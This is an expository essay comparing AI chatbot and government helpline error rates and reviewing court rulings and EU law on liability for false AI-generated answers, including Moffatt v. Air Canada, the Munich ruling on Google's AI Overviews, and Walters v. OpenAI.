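The chatbot compares much better with a helpline. If users noticed none of its errors, they would believe 10 wrong or incomplete answers in every 100. Callers to the American helpline would have had to notice 72% of the helpline's errors to do as well (1 − 10/36). That seems unlikely, since they didn't know the answer when they called. The chatbot is also easier to reach. Canadian callers in 2024–25 waited an average of 31 minutes for an agent, and only about a third of calls reached one.

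The British government treats helplines as one of the sources that GOV.UK Chat replaces. Trendall reports the government's estimate that some of its call centres take around 100,000 calls a day, up to half of them about matters the chatbot could handle. Singapore's government, by contrast, does not treat its new chatbot as a replacement for helplines, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

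In the Canadian results, helpline agents often got general questions wrong but mostly gave correct answers about callers' own individual tax and benefit accounts. This supports replacing helplines for general questions, but not for questions about a caller's account. GOV.UK Chat can't see anyone's account. Some people in the pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could, and GDS hopes eventually to transfer such users to an adviser.

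All these human error rates come from North America, and most are about forty years old. British helplines may do better, and GDS's assessors might have marked the American answers differently. GDS could find out by having callers ask the relevant helplines questions from its pilot, then giving the helplines' and the chatbot's answers to the same assessors. If British agents were right 64% of the time and the chatbot 90%, about 40 questions to each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

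## Court rulings on false AI answers

A taxpayer who relies on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the right amount of tax, but someone harmed by a company's AI may be able to sue the company. Unlike an audit, which measures how often a system is wrong, a court case usually decides who is legally responsible for one false statement. Judges have decided this by comparing the AI to something the law already covers, such as a book, a company's website or a list of search results. The law treats these sources so differently that the choice of comparison often decides the case.

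### Mushrooms and horseradish

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people sued the American publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* after using the book to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both had fallen critically ill and needed liver transplants. The publisher had bought finished copies from a British firm and had not written or edited the text.

Under product liability law, a manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it took all reasonable care. The federal appeals court refused to apply this rule to the contents of a book. It reasoned that a book's ideas and expression, unlike its paper and binding, are not a product, and that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing what they know. The court also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no general duty to check the facts in the books it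 sells.

Earlier courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges in *Winter* explained why the mushroom guide was different. A pilot uses a chart directly, as a hiker uses a compass, whereas the guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might count as a product if it failed to do what its makers designed it to do. A chatbot that identifies a mushroom from a photograph resembles both the chart and the guide, since people use it like an instrument but its answer reads like a page of the guide.

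The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. One reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and had a severe skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service separate from the physical newspaper, and the EU's product liability rules covered only the latter.

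Readers could still sue a careless author, or a publisher where national law allowed it, but they had to prove fault. If courts applied the same rule to AI answers, someone harmed by one would need to show that the company had been careless, not just that the answer was wrong.

### An airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the airline case the New York City official mentioned. In November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. But it linked to a page where the airline stated that it gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and got no refund.

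A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia treated an airline chatbot's false answer as negligent misrepresentation. For that claim, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it. The tribunal based the duty on the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and the airline had given it no information about how the chatbot worked.

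Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's answers, which the tribunal took to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether on a fixed page or in a chat window. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

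The airline also said that Moffatt could have followed the link and found the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a website more than another or check one against the other. This gives a customer misled by a chatbot the same protection as one misled by an ordinary web page. It is a kind of comparative standard, but it compares the company's duties for the two sources, not their error rates.

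The decision binds no other court, and it concerned a company describing its own rules. Air Canada knew its refund policy and could have checked the chatbot's answer against it. But a company that runs a general chatbot answers questions about millions of people and businesses, and it knows nothing about most of them.

### Two publishers and a scam

On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered Google to stop making false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews. According to the official German text, LG München I (2026), a search on 20 January combined the name of a publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested to anyone who typed the shop's name. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the AI Overview began by answering yes and said the shop was "known for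 dubious business practices". Another search six days later produced a similar summary.

The summaries linked the publishers to disreputable companies they had no connection to. According to the summaries, the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, demanded money that customers had already paid, withheld digital content people had bought, ignored calls and letters, and changed names to avoid being traced. According to one summary, the first publisher also billed people for services after phone calls that had never taken place.

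Both summaries cited a law firm's warning about another company. The warning didn't mention either publisher, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the disreputable companies.

The publishers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process the email and directed them to an online form, which they completed. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Some later summaries included a warning not to confuse the shop with the disreputable company, which suggests that the system could distinguish between the two.

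#### Why the summary counted as Google's own statement

German law lets a person or company demand an end to an unlawful attack on their reputation, even if the attacker was not at fault. It distinguishes direct interferers, who cause the harm themselves, from indirect interferers, who contribute in some other way, such as by helping people find someone else's statement. Courts had generally treated search engines as indirect interferers. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the court's theory of liability in the Munich case as unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary.

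The judges classed Google as a direct interferer. The system had summarised and evaluated the search results in its own words, under its own headings, and had advised readers on what to do. It also began by answering yes, which a list of links does not do. Google had introduced the system, offered it to the public and controlled its algorithms, so they held it responsible for the output.

The judges gave the most weight to claims that did not appear in any of the linked pages. Nobody else had made those claims, so they could only be Google's. In citation-audit terms, this part of the summary was ungrounded as well as false.

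Following its sources more closely would not have protected Google from every part of the order. Some of the other accusations may have come from customers' reviews, but the court held that Google had adopted them by rewriting them as its own statements. Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked whether the reviews were true. A company can therefore be liable for a summary that follows its sources if the summary presents an anonymous complaint as fact.

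#### Why the rules for search engines did not apply

Google relied on two rulings by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In 2013, the court held that Google was responsible in principle for its autocomplete suggestions, but normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. In 2018, it held that a search engine operator has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation of the law, because the internet would be unusable without search engines and an operator can't investigate every page before linking to it.

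Neither ruling was a good match, according to LG München I. Google cannot ask the author of every web page for proof, but it can compare its own summary with the pages it draws on. The summary also answers a question rather than proposing one, as an autocomplete suggestion does. People can still use the internet well without AI Overviews because the links remain.

This last argument depends on whether people can still use the source being replaced. If the summaries disappeared, people would lose some convenience but still have the search engine. In the experiment where a browser extension removed the summaries, participants reported that finding information was just as easy, which supports the judges on this point. The argument is weaker for a chatbot without a list of links to fall back on, and it may weaken for Google too if AI answers become the main way of searching.

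The judges also considered what the publishers could do if Google had only a search engine's duties. The publishers could not sue the websites, which had never made the false connection. They could make Google remove a claim only if it was obviously false, and an outsider can rarely tell at a glance whether a company is honest. The victims of many false summaries would have nobody to sue. For the same reasons, the court refused Google the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives companies that store other people's content.

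#### Why "users can check the links" failed

At the hearing, Google argued that people know they should not trust AI blindly and can use the links to check a summary. The judges accepted that this might be true, but said a speaker is not normally freed from liability because further research could disprove the statement. German press law already protects people from false headlines and teasers that make sense on their own, even when the full article corrects them, because many readers see only the front page. An AI Overview also makes sense on its own, and the summaries of the publishers contained no hint that they might be unreliable.

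Google's users open a cited source in about 1% of visits, which supports the comparison with front pages. In this case, a reader who opened the first link would have found an article about a different company, and many would have taken it as confirmation of the accusations.

The court added that the feature would lose much of its use if people generally regarded the summaries as unreliable and checked every link. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that reading a summary takes 10 seconds and checking the links takes 60. Someone who trusts the summary saves 50 seconds, but someone who reads it and then checks every link takes 70 seconds, 10 more than if they had started with the links. Google's defence relies on users doing this checking, which would remove the time saving.

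#### What counts as false in court

An auditor usually marks an answer wrong when it differs from a reference answer. The Munich judges instead treated the seriously damaging factual claims, such as the claim that the publishers withheld content, as false unless Google could show they were probably true. Complaints on review websites were not enough to show this.

The publishers bore the burden of proof for milder claims. They failed to stop Google from saying that they worked with a certain debt collector, because the claim did little damage to their reputation and they offered no evidence that it was untrue. The standard of proof therefore rose with the harm, much as the penalty for a wrong answer does in the scoring rule Kalai and colleagues proposed.

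The judges treated the statement that the shop was known for dubious practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is unreasonable. It lost that protection mainly because it rested on the invented connection. The judges also gave it less weight than a person's opinion because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. In this respect, they applied a stricter rule to the AI answer than they would have applied to the same words from a journalist.

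### A preliminary ruling and a different view from Berlin

The order is a preliminary injunction, which a court grants quickly and on limited evidence. It is not a final judgment or a binding precedent, according to The Next Web's *A German court says Google’s AI Overviews are Google’s own words*. Reuters reported on 12 June that Google would appeal (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). Google called the errors "specific and narrow" (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). Digital Policy Alert's regulation database lists the injunction as in force (*Germany*). In Germany, injunction cases cannot be appealed further to the Federal Court of Justice, so that court could settle the matter only through an ordinary lawsuit.

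Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected a claim against Google over the same feature. A perfume company had objected to AI answers that listed cheap imitations of its brands and linked to their sellers. In LG Berlin II (2026), the judges held that Google only provided the technical means of presenting other people's content. It did not steer what the answers said or give the impression that they were part of its own commercial communication. The judges thought an average user would recognise the answers as a collection of information from other websites. They regarded them as a "new search result format", in the words of The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*.

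The two courts disagree about how much control Google has and how an average user reads a summary, but they applied different laws to different complaints. The Berlin claim concerned trademarks, which Google infringes only if it uses the brand's name in its own commercial communication. The perfume company objected to the summaries naming its brands, whatever the source, while the Munich publishers objected to accusations that Google's AI had made up. A higher court could, without contradiction, hold Google liable for invented accusations and still let it summarise a shop's advertising.

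SKW Schwarz, a law firm that compared the two rulings, finds that both treat a provider as liable for an AI's output as if it had written the text itself, provided people understand the output as the provider's own statement. Researchers could test how people understand it by showing users a false accusation in an AI summary, in a list of links and in a newspaper, and asking who made the accusation.

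In a third German case, according to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a wrong AI Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the summary was not false.

### Warnings to users

In the American case *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), warnings helped OpenAI. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who writes about guns, gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit and asked for a summary. The chatbot first said it could not open the link, then produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The lawsuit did not mention Walters. Riehl had a copy of the real complaint, found within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it.

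A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial in May 2025. The judge found that, in the circumstances, no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. OpenAI's terms and the chatbot both carried warnings about errors, ChatGPT had responded that it could not read the document, and Riehl knew from experience that it made things up. The judge also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that the output had caused any harm.

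Walters argued that OpenAI was careless to release a system known to make such errors. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it had taken. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warned users about the rest, and Walters had not shown what a more careful company would have done. The reasoning leaves room for a permitted error rate, though the judge didn't say how high it could be.

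The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than they seem to. In the Georgia case, the only reader was Riehl, who was well informed and caught the error, so it misled no one. The Munich judges had to consider everyone who might search for the publishers, and the summaries carried no warning in the text. Walters also had to prove fault, which the publishers did not have to do to obtain an injunction.

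A warning should therefore help a company most when the reader has some reason to act on it. If courts accepted a standing notice as a complete defence, a company could escape liability with one sentence, even though the earlier experiments with reminders suggest that it would leave residual error almost unchanged. The Munich ruling doesn't settle whether a prominent warning would have changed the result, but its reasoning about front-page readers suggests that a general notice would not have been enough. The Next Web considers this the uncomfortable part for an industry that relies on such disclaimers.

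Another American dispute resembles the Munich case more closely. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says this was false and that customers cancelled contracts because of it. If so, readers believed the error and the company lost money, neither of which Walters could show in his case.

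### Software and information under the new EU rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats the developer as a manufacturer. People injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its developer was careless. But the directive's introductory text states that information is not a product, so the rules should not cover the content of digital files such as e-books.

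An AI answer is information produced by software, so lawyers can argue for either rule. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to leave horseradish on for hours, and it burns their skin. One argument is that the answer is content, like the advice in the Austrian newspaper, so the directive does not apply. The other is that the AI system failed at the task people use it for, so the software is defective. The second argument seems stronger for an app that calculates drug doses than for a general chatbot that retells a magazine article. The court in the newspaper case could separate the advice from the printed paper because the paper had no part in producing it, whereas software does produce a chatbot's answer.

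If courts adopt the second reading, a wrong sentence will bring liability without fault when a chatbot writes it but not when a newspaper prints the same sentence. A possible justification is that an injured reader can sue a careless columnist, while nobody wrote the chatbot's answer and an injured user would struggle to find out why the system produced it.

An American judge made a similar distinction in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. A mother had sued the makers of a chatbot app after her son's death. The judge allowed her product liability claims to continue to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas or expression in its conversations. Under a rule like this, it would be easier to sue over a health chatbot that never asks about allergies than over one that states a wrong dose.

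Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The fact that a better product is on sale doesn't by itself make it defective. Evans and colleagues propose a stricter test, which would judge each AI by what other AIs of its time could do. According to the directive's introductory text, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Companies also cannot exclude their liability by contract.

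It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. The Munich publishers suffered damage to their reputations and Moffatt lost money, so neither could have used it.

### One false statement and a permitted error rate

After the Munich ruling, Google told The Decoder that the "overwhelming majority" of its AI Overviews give accurate information (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Oumi's tests support this for short factual questions, but Google's statement doesn't address the publishers' complaint.

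An average accuracy rate does not show whether errors are concentrated on a few victims. Suppose people search for each of 1,000 companies 100 times, and 1% of the 100,000 summaries contain a false accusation. If the errors are evenly spread, each company is falsely accused once. If they all concern ten companies, every search for one of those ten returns a false accusation. Average accuracy is 99% in both cases. The Munich errors were concentrated, since searches on three dates over three weeks produced similar accusations.

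The victim of a false answer also gets no benefit from the AI's accurate ones. A comparative standard weighs an AI's errors against its benefits, which is reasonable when the same people receive both. Someone who asks Google a hundred questions may gain more from the right answers than they lose from the wrong ones. But the publishers were harmed by a false answer to other people's questions, and accurate answers to other users did not make up for that harm. Similarly, a newspaper that has published thousands of accurate stories is still responsible for one that falsely accuses a shop of fraud.

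Even the comparative standard would have favoured the publishers, if applied to them alone. The links that the AI answer replaced contained none of the connections it invented about the publishers, so they would have done the publishers less harm.

A company's overall record can matter in other kinds of case, depending on what the law requires.

| Ruling or law | What decides liability | Use of a low overall error rate |
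|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | Whether the company took reasonable care | Possible evidence of care |
| OpenAI, Georgia | Whether a reasonable reader would believe the statement, and whether the company was at fault | Possible evidence of care |
| Google, Munich | Whether the statement unlawfully damages the victim | None |
| EU product liability | Whether the software is as safe as people are entitled to expect | Possible evidence of safety |

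Under the Munich ruling, Google might still not be liable for some errors. The judges considered whether its duty to check a summary might begin only after a complaint, but left the question open because the publishers had complained. Under such a rule, Google would not be liable for an accusation that nobody had reported, but would have to investigate once somebody did. That would suit errors Google could not have anticipated, but would give less protection to a victim who learns of the accusation only after losing customers.

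After an injunction, Google must almost never repeat the banned claims. This is hard to ensure with AI Overviews because, as LG Berlin II noted, the system writes a new text for each search. If each search had a 1 in 1,000 chance of repeating a banned accusation, the chance of at least one repetition over 5,000 searches would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Google had argued that the original texts no longer appeared, but the Munich judges found that nothing reliably prevented their return. German courts can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation, but only if Google is at fault. Google's safest course is to show no summary for searches about these publishers.

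#### What liability does to the error rate

Liability for single statements also affects average accuracy, because it gives companies a reason to prevent errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 false accusations a year, each causing €5,000 of damage, and an extra check costing €200,000 would prevent 80 of them. The check would save the company €400,000 in compensation if every victim recovered the full damage, but only €40,000 if one victim in ten sued, so the company would pay for it only in the first case.

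The Munich publishers could find the accusations by searching for their own name, but people whom a chatbot falsely accuses in a private answer often have no way to find out. Lawsuits therefore can't replace audits that measure how often a system makes damaging claims, and a regulator would still have to set the maximum acceptable rate.

Liability can also make AI companies too cautious, since they pay for false accusations but earn little from true warnings. Suppose an AI answers 100 questions about suspicious businesses. Each of its 95 correct warnings saves readers €50, or €4,750 in total, and each of its five false accusations costs the accused business €500, or €2,500 in total. The answers do more good than harm, but an AI company that had to pay the €2,500 and earned €10 from advertising would stop giving them.

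Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that no one can make AI answers entirely correct, and suggests that Google might remove AI Overviews in Germany if a higher court upholds the ruling. Chatbot companies would have to give up most of their service to do the same, so some might leave any country that adopted the rule. Google has the less drastic option of withholding the summary only when someone asks whether a company is a fraud, and showing just the links. Readers would lose some correct warnings but find others in the linked pages, such as the law firm's article, which named the right company.
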